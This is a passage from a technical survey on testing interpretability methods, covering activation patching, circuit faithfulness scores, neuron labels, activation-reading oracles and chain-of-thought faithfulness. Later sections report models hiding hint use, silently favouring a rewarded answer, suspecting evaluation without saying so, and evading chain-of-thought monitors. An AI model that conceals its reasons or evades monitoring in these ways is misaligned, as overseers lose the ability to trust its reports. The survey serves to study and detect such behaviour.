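$$h = (x,\,0,\,x), \qquad y = 0\cdot h_1 + 2h_2 + h_3 = x.$$

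The signal travels through $h_3$. The unit $h_1$ varies with the input but has no effect on the output, and $h_2$ could affect the output but is always 0.

Patching from a run with $x = 5$ into a run with $x = 1$, along the direction halfway between $h_1$ and $h_2$, changes the hidden units to (3, 2, 1) and the output to 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The output changes because the variation in $h_1$ has switched on the dormant unit $h_2$. Since $h_3$ still holds the old value, the patch only appears to have found where the network stores its input. Copying both $h_1$ and $h_2$ in full gives (5, 0, 1), and the output stays at 1.

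Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019. The task was indirect object identification (IOI), such as completing "After Mary and John sat down, John passed the salt to" with "Mary". They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching it has a chosen effect, in this case making the model prefer "John". In the MLP (a block of ordinary neurons) of layer 8, patching the direction cut the logit difference, the model's score for "Mary" minus its score for "John", by 46.7%. Patching the entire MLP raised it by 8%. At least three quarters of the dimensions in this MLP's activations have no effect on its output. After the part of the direction in those dimensions was removed, the patch cut the logit difference by only 13.5%. Patching a direction in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output,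 cut the logit difference by 140.7%, and by 127.5% after the same kind of check.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that the check would also reject correct explanations. In the small network, they calculate that patching only the connected part of the $h_3$ direction moves the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5. However, the patching formula requires a direction of length 1, and they leave that part at its reduced length. Rescaling it to length 1 gives an output of 5. The misleading direction also gives 5 under this check, because only one direction in this hidden layer, (0, 2, 1), affects the output. So the check can't separate the good direction from the bad one here. This supports their doubts about the example but not their calculation. The check is more informative in GPT-2's MLP, which has hundreds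 of connected directions.

They also consider the GPT-2 evidence weak, because the MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases. When they reran the experiment, they got about 4% for the MLP and 70% for the residual stream. They add that a fall in probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 halves the logit difference without changing any answer. That is true, but halving is a substantial change in GPT-2, where the average logit difference starts at about 3.5. The right name goes from being 33 times as likely as the wrong one to about six times as likely.

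Wu and colleagues reject the word "illusion" and think these pathways reflect how networks store information. Even so, a successful patch along a trained direction shows only that the direction can control the output, not that the model normally uses it.

### Parts that compensate for each other

An ablation can also make an important component look unimportant. Suppose head A, one of the attention heads that move information between words, adds 3 to the logit difference, and head B adds nothing. If B starts adding 2 whenever A is missing, ablating A lowers the logit difference by only 1.

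McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found this kind of compensation in language models recalling facts. When they ablated one attention layer, another made up for some of the loss. This happened even in models trained without dropout, the practice of switching off random units during training, which could otherwise have explained it. A small drop after ablating a component is therefore weak evidence that it doesn't matter. Measuring what the component adds directly to the output, or ablating it together with suspected backups, is a better test.

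### Corruption, metric and ablation

Zhang and Nanda compared two ways of corrupting a prompt, replacing key words with similar ones and adding random noise to the vectors that represent them. When GPT-2 XL recalled facts, the peak importance measured in its middle layers was two to five times as high with noise as with replacement. Noise may disrupt more than the information it is meant to remove. On IOI sentences, the "name mover" heads, which copy a name to the end of the sentence, normally give 0.58 of their attention to the right name. Under noise, the two names get 0.26 and 0.21. Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative, but recommend replacement whenever suitable words exist.

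They also advise against measuring effects by the probability of the right answer. One head in the IOI circuit lowers the score of the right name. After replacement, that name's average probability was only 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than 0.03 on average. Detecting a head required a drop of about 0.027, and patching this head produced a smaller one. Logit difference has no such floor and did detect the head.

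Scores for whole circuits are just as sensitive to the ablation method. Wang and others reported that their IOI circuit recovered 87% of GPT-2's logit difference. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) varied the method and got scores above 100% and below 0% for the same circuit. Ablating connections (edges) gave higher scores than ablating whole components. Taking replacement activations from another prompt gave lower scores than using averages, and ablating at every word position lowered them further.

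A circuit's score also depends on whether the results are averaged before or after dividing by the full model's. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Dividing the totals gives 4/4.1, or about 98%. Averaging the separate percentages, 75% and 1,000%, gives about 538%. Miller and colleagues found scores in the tens of thousands of percent on single prompts, so a circuit can average near 100% while matching the model on few individual prompts.

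These choices partly define the task. Replacing activations with their averages over IOI sentences keeps whatever the sentences have in common, such as the fact that a name comes next. Setting activations to zero removes this shared information too, so the circuit must also include the components that make the model output a name.

### Turning "this is the circuit" into tests

Shi and others (2024) developed statistical tests of three properties that a circuit should have: it reproduces the model's behaviour (preservation), the behaviour depends on the circuit and not on the rest of the network (localisation), and the circuit has no superfluous parts (minimality). Passing the preservation test alone proves little, because the whole network would pass it too. Redundancy makes localisation hard to satisfy, because backup components outside the circuit may still produce the behaviour.

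*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) notes that many published circuits fail strict tests of both sufficiency and necessity. It cites Shi and others, and a separate study that searched for inputs on which circuits fail. The IOI circuit, for example, fails systematically on some ordinary inputs.

Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, measured preservation for four published circuits. They replaced the signals outside each circuit with activations from other prompts and counted how often the circuit gave the same answer as the full model. For the task of completing a range of years, they counted any valid year as correct.

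| Published circuit | Score on new prompts |
|---|---|
| Greater-than (completing a range of years) | 99.67% |
| IOI | 99.00% |
| Acronym letters | 87.67% |
| Python docstrings | 34.00% |

The original test of the docstring circuit was more lenient. It ran the model on corrupted prompts and reset the circuit's components to their values from a clean run, which also lets clean information flow through connections outside the circuit.

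Comparing a circuit with random circuits of the same size shows whether its good score is better than chance. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) made this comparison for circuits that track whether a noun refers to something alive, in GPT-2 and three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. At the size where the discovered circuits first reached 85% faithfulness, they scored 85.6 to 93.5 percentage points higher than the random ones, so the random circuits scored near zero.

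### Many circuits for one behaviour

Méloux and others (2025) listed every candidate explanation of some toy networks. They found that several structurally different circuits could meet the usual criteria, as could different interpretations of those circuits and different matches to an algorithm. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, this happened even for random networks. One possible cause is overdetermination, where several mechanisms are each sufficient. A search that stops at the first good circuit would miss the other explanations.

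However, different circuits can implement the same mechanism. Makou and colleagues studied a copying task, in which a model reads "A B C D … A B C" and should answer "D". They varied how common the tokens were in the training data and extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models. The circuits for rare and common tokens had different connections, but those connections also helped with tokens of other frequencies. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most frequency groups recovered at least 99% of circuit performance. As a control, they trained small transformers to copy under one cue and answer from memory under another, and their method detected the two mechanisms.

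The shared mechanism appeared only when the circuit contained exactly the connections that the search had selected. Many researchers instead keep every outgoing connection of each selected component, and doing so raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

### Why the mapping needs limits

In causal abstraction, a researcher proposes a simple algorithm and specifies which activations represent each of its variables. For IOI, one variable might be "the repeated name came first". The researcher swaps the corresponding activations between two runs and checks how often the model's answer matches the algorithm's prediction.

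Sutter and others (2025) showed that, without limits on the mapping, this method can find algorithms even in random networks. Suppose a layer only stores two bits, $a$ and $b$. No straight line separates the cases where they differ, (0, 1) and (1, 0), from the cases where they match, (0, 0) and (1, 1), so a linear mapping can't find the variable "$a$ and $b$ differ" in this layer. An unrestricted mapping can find it perfectly with a four-row lookup table, even though the layer never compares the bits. A random layer usually gives different inputs different activations, so a lookup table works there too. The mapping can also pass swap tests by supplying an activation that makes the later layers give the predicted answer, if one exists, so the researcher attributes to the network a computation that the mapping performs.

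Allowing only linear mappings rules out this trick, but it also misses any variable that the network stores non-linearly. Linear mappings can still mislead, since the misleading direction in GPT-2's MLP was also linear. Wu and colleagues add that researchers should train a mapping on many examples and test it on others. They criticise an experiment in which Makelov and colleagues trained a direction on a single pair of facts, because such a direction may only produce the answer it was trained to produce.

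### Models with known circuits

Researchers have built models with known circuits to test methods for finding circuits. Tracr compiles a short program directly into the weights of a tiny transformer. One such model calculates the proportion of characters so far that are "x".

Even here, the correct circuit depends on the ablation. One connection in this model carries only the positions of the characters, which are the same for every input. Setting the connection to zero destroys that information, but copying in its value from another input changes nothing, so the connection belongs to the circuit only under the first ablation. Conmy and others counted it as part of the circuit but searched with three methods based on copying, all of which appeared to fail. When Miller and colleagues checked the results against the correct circuit for the ablation used, and tested connections throughout, all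 three methods recovered the circuit perfectly.

InterpBench uses small transformers trained to contain a specified circuit, so their weights should look more natural than those of compiled models. Forcing a model to learn a given algorithm may still make it unlike ordinary models, but with normal training the true algorithm would be unknown.

Geng and colleagues ran four search methods on ten InterpBench tasks. The best was EAP-IG, which uses gradients, averaged as in Integrated Gradients, to estimate the effect of patching each connection. Its circuits agreed with the full model on at least 99.7% of answers on every task. On nine of the ten tasks, they agreed with the model more often than the planted circuit, which was the same size. Agreement with the model is therefore not enough to show that a method has recovered the planted mechanism.

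The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), published by Mueller and others in 2025, has one part on finding circuits and another on finding where a model represents a particular variable. Makou and colleagues report that a version of EAP-IG had the best average score for circuits, though other gradient-based methods were still competitive.

### When the score prefers the worse circuit

Search methods use a score to choose between circuits, usually the similarity between the circuit's output probabilities and the model's. Geng and colleagues tested how often, in a pair of circuits, the one with the better score matched the model's answer on fewer new prompts. On the four tasks with published circuits, this happened in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the search method.

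Many of these mistakes were small. For EAP-IG, which had the highest rate, the circuit ranked higher was worse by 1.1 percentage points on average, or about three answers in 300. Setting signals to zero caused much larger mistakes. Among edited versions of the greater-than circuit, the score then ranked the worse one higher in 53.4% of pairs, with an average gap of 25.5 points. Geng and colleagues' measure of which circuit is better also relies on ablation, so it doesn't independently establish the true mechanism.

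They attribute the errors to the unfamiliar signals that the circuit receives once everything around it has changed. To test this, they took 100 wrongly ranked pairs and restored some of the original signals outside the circuits, which corrected the ranking in 96 pairs. Their search allowed up to 50 attempts per pair, which made success easier, but they counted a correction only if it also worked on new prompts.

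### Circuit tracing in larger models

Circuit tracing first builds a replacement model by swapping each MLP for a transcoder, a network that approximates the MLP's output using a few features at a time, much as an SAE approximates activations. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) explains that the method also freezes the attention patterns. It then produces a graph of how features influence one another and the answer for a single prompt. An accurate graph of the replacement model can therefore still be wrong about the original model.

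The remedy is to intervene in the original model, as *DifFRACT* (2026) did with FLUX.1[schnell], an image generator. For each of 86 graphs, the researchers switched off features one at a time and compared the effects with the graph's predictions. The predictions worked well for the most influential pairs of features, and the researchers judged the overall match comparable to earlier results for a language model. The graphs came from the paper's own case studies, so they may not be typical.

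A tracing study can also state in advance what would count against its claim. Hanna and Ameisen (2026) did this when they studied whether language models plan rhymes. They required a feature for the rhyming word to be active before the model writes that word, and to causally affect whether the model writes it.

### What a circuit claim should report

*CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, rates circuits on six properties because a single faithfulness score can reverse the ranking of methods. One of its checks uses paraphrases and distracting text, which should leave the score unchanged, and swaps of names or roles, which change the right answer. For a claim about a circuit, a tester should ask for:

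- the prompts, the corruption, the replacement values, the word positions and the metric, with results for at least one other reasonable choice
- whether the ablation applied to components or connections, matching how the researchers defined the circuit
- the behaviour of the circuit alone, and of the network without the circuit
- the spread across prompts, including the worst cases
- the scores of random circuits of the same size, and the result of the same search on a network with random weights
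- the overlap between circuits from separate samples, and how well each works on the other samples
- for a patched direction, results on examples not used to find it, the effect of patching the whole component, and the effect after removing any part that can't reach the output

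## Testing explanations given in words

Heat maps and circuits need interpretation, but a language model can write its explanation in plain English. It might label a neuron, describe another model's activations, or give reasons for its own answer. Any of these explanations can be plausible without being faithful, because a language model can write a convincing one from general knowledge alone.

### One neuron with three meanings

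To label a neuron, researchers usually collect the inputs that activate it most and look for what they have in common. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, tried this with 624,712 sentences from four sources, and the pattern they found for neuron 221 in BERT's last layer depended on the source. Among questions from Quora, the neuron seemed to respond to those about the meaning of songs. In one set of Wikipedia sentences, its top matches began with dates. In sentences from novels, they described people taking things out of a pocket, coat or briefcase.

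Two annotators then looked at sets of ten sentences without knowing which sets were top matches and which were chosen at random. Both found a pattern in 80% of the top-match sets for neurons, compared with 14% of the randomly chosen sets. But both also found a pattern in 82% of the top-match sets for random directions in BERT's activations, which nobody would expect to stand for a concept. Across the four sources, a neuron had 2.5 different patterns on average.

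BERT places similar sentences close together, and sentences from each dataset occupy their own region. The sentences furthest along any direction therefore tend to resemble each other. In another dataset, a different cluster is furthest along the same direction. Bolukbasi and colleagues did find neurons whose activation rose or fell steadily with the frequency of a word, though some of these trends held only within one dataset. They recommend testing every label on several datasets. Testers should also include random directions, because a pattern in the top ten sentences means little if random directions produce one just as often.

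### Testing a label in both directions

A label implies that the neuron responds to everything the label covers and to nothing else. Looking only at the inputs that activate the neuron most strongly can't test the first part, because it leaves out any inputs that the label covers but that don't activate the neuron.

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tested both predictions. The labels came from Bills and others (2023), who had GPT-4 label about 300,000 neurons in the language model GPT-2 XL and gave each label a score. Huang and colleagues randomly selected 300 of the roughly 1,700 labels that scored at least 0.8 out of 1. On average, the neurons responded to 64% of the examples that their labels covered (precision), and the labels covered 50% of what activated the neurons (recall). A neuron labelled "days of the week" did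 not activate on "Thursday" in one sentence but became active in another about Philadelphia. The labels still carried some information, since labels paired with random neurons scored zero on a combination of the two measures.

The original score missed these errors because of how it chose its examples. GPT-4 read the label and predicted the neuron's activations on ten pieces of text, and the score was the correlation between predicted and real activations. Five of the ten contained the neuron's strongest activations, and the other five were random. Suppose the label is "the years 2000 and 2001", but the neuron responds only to "2000". The error can show up only if a random piece of text contains "2001". If a fraction $n$ of all texts do, the chance of this is

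$$1-(1-n)^5 \approx 5n.$$

With $n = 0.001$, the label would get a perfect score about 99.5% of the time, even though half of what it covers is wrong.

Huang and colleagues also tested whether GPT-2 XL uses the neurons as their labels suggest. In one type of test, the model completes "The year after 2023 is". The tester replaces the activations of neurons labelled "years" with their values from the same prompt about 2000. If the labels are right, the model should now answer "2001". On most tasks, choosing neurons by their GPT-4 labels worked about as well as choosing them at random. Choosing neurons whose activations correlated with the relevant words worked much better.

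Changing a single neuron did not change the model's behaviour in any task, so the failure may be partly due to using neurons as the unit to explain. A label could correctly describe one of several hundred neurons that act together. Labels are also often too vague to test. More than 30% of those in the 2023 project contained the words "related to", and it isn't clear whether the label "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" covers question marks.

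### Scores that can't tell "pet" from "animal"

Researchers have used many scores to rate labels. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) shows that almost all of them compare two lists. One records how active the neuron is on each input, and the other records whether the label applies to that input. In the paper's example, a neuron responds to pets, and the inputs are pictures of a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. One of the scores, intersection over union (IoU), is the number of pictures where the neuron is active and the label applies, divided by the number where at least one of these is true.

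| Label | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet (correct) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If a neuron responds to pets, the label "animal" has perfect recall because it fits every input that activates the neuron, while the label "dog" has perfect precision because every dog activates it. Both labels are wrong, so neither measure is enough by itself. People commonly check a label by judging whether it fits the inputs that activate the neuron most strongly. This measures only recall, so it favours labels that are too general.

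Oikarinen and colleagues turn the example into two sanity checks. The missing labels test starts with a correct label and randomly removes half of the inputs it applies to, which makes the label too narrow. The extra labels test adds random inputs until the label applies to twice as many, which makes it too broad. A good score should fall by at least 0.001 in both tests. They ran the tests on real neurons and on idealised ones that match a concept perfectly. A score passed if it fell for more than 90% of neurons in every case.

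Only five of the 18 scores passed: correlation, cosine similarity, F1 (the harmonic mean of precision and recall), IoU, and AUPRC, which summarises precision and recall over all possible thresholds. The table shows how often selected scores fell for real neurons. Its last column comes from a separate test on neurons with a known meaning, such as those in an image classifier's final layer. A value of 1 in that column means every correct label scored higher than every wrong one, and random guessing gives about 0.

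| Score | Fell with missing labels | Fell with extra labels | Result on known neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | 0.88 |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% | 0.87 |
| AUPRC | 95.6% | 99.5% | 0.84 |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% | 0.81 |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | 0.81 |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | 0.80 |
| AUC | 95.0% | 59.2% | 0.77 |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | 0.72 |
| Recall | 98.7% | 0.0% | 0.67 |
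| Correlation, half of the inputs being top matches | 87.8% | 60.3% | 0.66 |

Most failures come from neurons that are rarely active. Suppose a neuron responds to 10 of 100,000 inputs and the tester adds 10 wrong inputs to a perfect label. Accuracy falls from 1 to 0.9999, too little to notice, while IoU falls from 1 to 0.5. This matters especially for SAEs, whose features are designed to be rarely active. The last row is close to the score that Bills and others used. Correlation is a good measure, but filling half the sample with top matches makes it behave like recall.

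Precision did nearly as well as F1 on known neurons despite failing a sanity check, so the checks are better for finding what a score misses than for ranking scores. Even if a score passes them, that doesn't show that training produced what the label describes. Heap and colleagues found that features from a transformer with random weights can also have accurate labels, so the tester still needs a null model.

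### Models that read activations

A language model can describe a whole set of activations instead of labelling one neuron at a time. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them. In their example, the other model has learned to play Taboo, where it must get the user to guess the word "tree" without saying it. The oracle reads the activations and names the word.

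A correct answer could have come from any of three sources. The activations might encode what the target, the model being explained, has computed. They might preserve only the prompt, so that the describer reconstructs the text and answers from that. Or the answer might already be stored in the describer's own weights.

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) separated these possibilities in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* They tested two older methods, Patchscopes and LIT, on models with about 8 billion parameters. Patchscopes, which requires no training, copies an activation into a second model's prompt, while LIT trains the second model on questions and answers about activations.

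The first test used factual questions from earlier studies, such as what a country's currency is. LIT, a method for describing a model's activations in words, got 64% right with Llama, and so did an ordinary copy of Llama that saw only the prompt. Another model was then trained to reconstruct the prompt from the activations. An ordinary Llama that answered from this reconstruction did better than LIT on four of six topics. Success on these questions is therefore no evidence that a method like LIT reveals anything beyond the prompt.

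For a harder test, they invented people with attributes such as a favourite food or board game, and controlled which model learned about them. The table gives the range of accuracy across six attributes.

| Who had learned the facts | Patchscopes | LIT | What a faithful describer should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target only | 0.00 | 0.00 | Report the facts |
| Both | 0.18–0.47 | 0.15–0.33 | Report the facts |
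| Describer only | 0.24–0.50 | 0.12–0.45 | Score 0 |

The bottom row is the clearest evidence that the describer can give answers that don't come from the target, because the target had never learned the facts in those answers. Some answers may have been lucky guesses, but a guess doesn't come from the target either. Lucky guesses are especially likely with Patchscopes, which makes many attempts and counts as correct if any of them contains the answer.

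The zeros in the top row are harder to interpret, since the activations may not have contained the facts. In the version of the test where both models had learned the facts, even a linear probe trained on the target's activations was right only 18–38% of the time, though each attribute had at most ten possible values.

In another version, Li and colleagues shuffled the attributes so that they no longer matched what people might guess from a name. The describers then did better at giving the original, stereotypical attributes than the ones the target had learned. These experiments did not directly test Activation Oracles, which use more varied training, but they are a good reason to test the oracles in the same way.

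### Asking an oracle ten times

In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that these tools invent facts and often give answers too vague to be wrong. To make training depend less on reconstructing the prompt, they split a model's reasoning text in two, gave the oracle activations from the first part and asked about the second. With this and other changes, the oracle's overall score on their benchmark rose from 0.244 to 0.435, where 0 is chance. They warn that the language models that graded open-ended answers were unreliable.

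An easier remedy is to ask the same question ten times and keep an answer only if at least eight of the ten responses agree on it. In the Taboo game, 46.6% of unfiltered answers were right. The filter kept answers for 19.4% of the items, and 94.3% of those were right. Per 100 items, that is about 18 right answers and one wrong one, compared with 47 right and 53 wrong without the filter. However, the filter would not catch an oracle that consistently guesses a person's favourite food from their name.

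Bauer and colleagues also found two ways a test can make an oracle look worse than it is. First, a test can count only the oracle's final answers, though some oracles answer "no" to almost every yes-or-no question. When asked whether a model was flattering the user, one oracle was right 50% of the time, but its AUC was 0.83, so the score it gave "yes" relative to "no" still carried information. Second, a test can give the oracle too few activations. When asked why a model was about to change course in its reasoning, the oracle scored 1.26 out of 5 with the last token's activation and 2.10 with the activations of the last 50 tokens. Only the second score beat that of a language model given only the text.

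### Rebuilding the activation from its description

Natural Language Autoencoders (NLAs) don't need questions with known answers. As Anthropic explains, nobody can directly check what an activation encodes, so its researchers have a second model try to rebuild the activation from the description. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train a describer $V$ and a rebuilder $R$ together to reduce the average error

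$$\|h - R(V(h))\|^2,$$

where $h$ is the activation. The finished NLAs explained 60–80% of the variance.

A description can contain false claims and still allow a good reconstruction. For a text about Korean historical records, the NLA's description included a source that wasn't in the text. A wrong detail like this could still help the rebuilder, because it points to the right country and period. The rate of false claims about the text stayed roughly flat as training reduced the reconstruction error. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted claims one at a time, removing true ones damaged the reconstruction more on average than removing false ones, but the results were too noisy to check a single claim.

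Two other signals were more useful. Claims about the theme of a text were right more often than names or quotations, and claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. But these results cover only claims about the text, which anyone can check by reading it, and may not hold for claims about what the model is thinking.

General knowledge also enters through the training. Before the two models learn to rebuild activations, they are trained on Claude Opus 4.5's guesses about what a language model would be processing at a given point. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases. They found little sign that the describer had learned a private code that only the rebuilder could decode, since paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points or translating them into French barely affected the reconstruction.

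The strongest check is to edit a description and see whether the target's behaviour changes. Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the NLA's description suggested that it was planning to use "rabbit" as the rhyme. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout the description, along with related words, and used the rebuilder to turn both versions into activations. They then added the difference to the model's activations. About half the time, the poem ended in "mouse" or "house" instead. This supports the claim about the planned rhyme, but not necessarily the description's other claims.

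### Fewer inventions, but little detail

In *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (September 2026), Zhao, He and colleagues try to reduce invented content by splitting the describer's job between two models. One model reconstructs the original text from an activation without seeing any question, and another answers questions using only that reconstruction. Further training rewards reconstructions that preserve the gist, details, names and numbers.

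The method, called AVPO, was tested on 250 one-sentence summaries of patients' notes. It invented a patient's name in 10% of cases, compared with 87–99% for three rival methods, including an Activation Oracle. But it gave the correct name in only 3% of cases, compared with 1–9% for the rivals. It got the patient's sex right 70% of the time, no better than a model given no information, while the Activation Oracle got it right 99% of the time.

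The rate of invented names probably fell because the model writing the reconstruction is never asked a question such as "What is the patient's name?", which invites a made-up answer. The extra training doesn't explain the drop, because the rate was 6% before that training and 10% after. Zhao and colleagues didn't include NLAs in the comparison.

AVPO also has a narrower aim than the other tools, because it is meant to recover the prompt, which a tester usually has already. It can show what an activation preserves, but it isn't designed to show what the target computed from the prompt, which is the part Li and colleagues found missing.

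### Giving a model a hint

A chain of thought comes from the model that gives the answer, so one might expect it to be more reliable. The usual test is to give the model a reason for its answer that the tester knows about:

1. Ask a multiple-choice question and record the answer.
2. Ask it again with a hint that points to a different option, such as a note that a professor thinks the answer is C.
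3. Keep the cases where the model switches to the hinted option.
4. Check whether the reasoning text in those cases mentions that the hint influenced the answer.

For a model that reads X-rays and writes out its reasoning, the hint could be the metal token.

Turpin and others (2023) established this kind of test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. In one version, they made A the correct option in every example question in the prompt. In others, they suggested an answer. Such hints lowered accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points on a set of reasoning tasks, and the models wrote plausible arguments for the wrong answers. The researchers reviewed 426 of these explanations, and only one mentioned the hint.

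*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen and others, 2025) used six kinds of hint to test newer models that, unlike those in the earlier study, were trained to reason at length before answering. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reported using the hint in 25% of the cases where it had done so, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

Figures like these need a correction because some answers change between runs even without a hint. Suppose a tester asks 100 questions with four options each. In 30 cases the model switches to the hinted option, and in 10 it switches to one of the two options that are neither hinted nor its first answer. That is about five chance switches per option, so about 25 of the 30 switches are due to the hint. If 10 explanations mention using the hint, the corrected rate is 40% (10/25) rather than 33% (10/30).

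Testers can combine the hint test with evidence from inside the model, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did in a 2026 experiment. They asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, while a formula in its instructions indicated that even numbers earn a reward. The model always gave an odd number when the formula was absent, but almost always gave an even one when it was present, and never mentioned the reward. The reward did appear in an NLA's descriptions of the model's activations. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in those descriptions and altered the activations to match, odd answers became much more common. They caution that the behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and they couldn't reproduce it through the public version of the model.

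The researchers also looked for signs that the model suspected it was being tested. On 10 of 16 evaluations, the NLA's descriptions expressed this suspicion in more than 5% of transcripts, and on seven of those ten the model never wrote that it was suspicious. False alarms seem to have been rare, since the NLA flagged only two of 50 ordinary coding transcripts, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. In a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, though, the NLA detected suspicion less often than the model's own text expressed it, probably because the researchers sampled only 50 tokens from each long response.

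### Consistent texts can still be unfaithful

Parcalabescu and Frank (2024), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, argue that most tests of this kind don't measure faithfulness. The tester changes the input and compares the model's answer with its explanation, but both are outputs, so the comparison only shows whether the outputs are consistent with each other. Two networks that give the same answers and explanations on every prompt would get the same score, even if only one of them computed its answers the way its explanations describe.

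The objection weakens a good result more than a bad one. If adding a hint reliably changes the answer and the text gives only other reasons, the text has left out a cause, whatever happened inside the network. But if the text mentions the hint, the rest of the reasoning could still be inaccurate, and a model might mention every hint it is given, including those that don't affect its answer. A tester should therefore also count how often the text lists a hint as a reason when the hint didn't change the answer.

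Parcalabescu and Frank propose a measure, CC-SHAP, which compares how much each part of the input contributes to the answer with how much it contributes to the explanation. They present it as a measure of self-consistency, not faithfulness. It relies on SHAP, so its results depend on what replaces the words it removes.

### When the model needs the text

Someone monitoring a model may only need its text to reveal a dangerous plan, not to give a complete account of its reasoning. The text is more likely to reveal the plan if the model can't carry it out without writing down the steps. A model can easily use a hint such as "the professor thinks it's C" while writing about something else, because using the hint requires no written steps.

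*When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons and others, 2025) distinguishes text that justifies an answer after the fact from text that is part of the computation. When tasks were hard enough to require written reasoning, models had difficulty hiding what they were doing from a monitor unless they got substantial help. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, similarly found in 2025 that when a hint was so complex that a model had to work through it in writing, the text nearly always revealed that the model had used it.

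A tester can check whether a model needs written reasoning for a task by having it answer without any. If its accuracy barely drops, the reasoning it usually writes may be only a justification. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham and others (2023) ran related tests in which they cut the reasoning short or inserted a mistake, then checked whether the answer changed. If the answer stays the same, the model probably didn't depend on the part that was removed or changed.

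A model can often do simple arithmetic without writing out the steps. In one case, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues required Claude Opus 4.6 to use a calculation tool that they had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict, and nothing in its text showed where the answer came from. Both the NLA and a circuit-tracing graph indicated that it had already worked out 491 while reading the question.

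The tester has to repeat these checks for each new model, because a more capable model can do more without writing anything down. In September 2026, OpenAI stated that monitorability, meaning how well an observer can detect a model's behaviour from its reasoning, had decreased in its GPT-6 Astra model. Even when a model needs to write out its reasoning to complete a task, the reasons it gives may still be false, since researchers have trained models to give false reasons for what they do.

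## Testing methods that trace outputs to training examples

For the Mount Sinai patient, a tracing method lists training X-rays and predicts how much the pneumonia score would have changed without each one. Unlike a heat map, this prediction has a right answer defined by an experiment called leave-one-out retraining, in which researchers delete the X-ray, retrain the network and look at the new score. Because this takes a full training run for every X-ray on the list, tracing methods estimate the result instead, and testers compare the estimates with a limited number of real retrainings.

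### Estimating a deletion without retraining

The best-known estimate is the influence function, which Koh and Liang brought from statistics to machine learning in 2017. Training looks for the weights $\theta$ that minimise the average loss over $n$ examples, where the loss $\ell$ measures how wrong the model is on one example. Each example pulls the weights towards values that suit it, and deleting example $z$ removes its pull. The new weights should be roughly

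$$\theta_{-z} \approx \theta + \frac{1}{n}H^{-1}\nabla\ell(z).$$

The gradient $\nabla\ell(z)$ gives the direction and strength of the pull. The Hessian $H$ describes how sharply the average loss curves, and the weights move less in directions where it curves sharply. For the effect on a test case $t$, multiply by that case's own gradient:

$$\text{change in loss on } t \approx \frac{1}{n}\nabla\ell(t)^\top H^{-1}\nabla\ell(z).$$

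A positive result means that the model would do worse on $t$ without $z$.

The mean of a list of numbers is a model with one weight, $\theta$, since it minimises the average of $\frac{1}{2}(x-\theta)^2$. The mean of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 20 is 8. The gradient for the number 20 is 8 − 20 = −12 and the curvature is 1, so the estimated mean without 20 is 8 − 12/5 = 5.6. The actual mean without it is 5. For a list of $n$ numbers, the estimated change is always $(n-1)/n$ of the true change, so it is 20% too small here but only 0.1% too small with 1,000 numbers. Because this factor is the same for every number in the list, the estimates still rank the numbers correctly by their effect on the mean.

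The estimated loss is less accurate. Removing 20 lowers the loss on a test value of 4 from 8 to 0.5, a drop of 7.5. The formula predicts a drop of 4 × 12/5 = 9.6, which would leave a loss of −1.6, but a squared error can't be negative. The formula is a linear approximation around the current weights, so it works only when a deletion changes little.

### Comparing the estimates with retraining

The formula also assumes that the loss has a single lowest point and that training has reached it. Neural networks usually violate both assumptions. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, compared the formula's estimates with the results of retraining. On a small dataset of iris flowers, where they could compute the Hessian exactly, the rank correlation was 0.97 for a network with weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and 0.508 for one without. Widening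 a network from 8 units to 50 lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and adding layers lowered it too.

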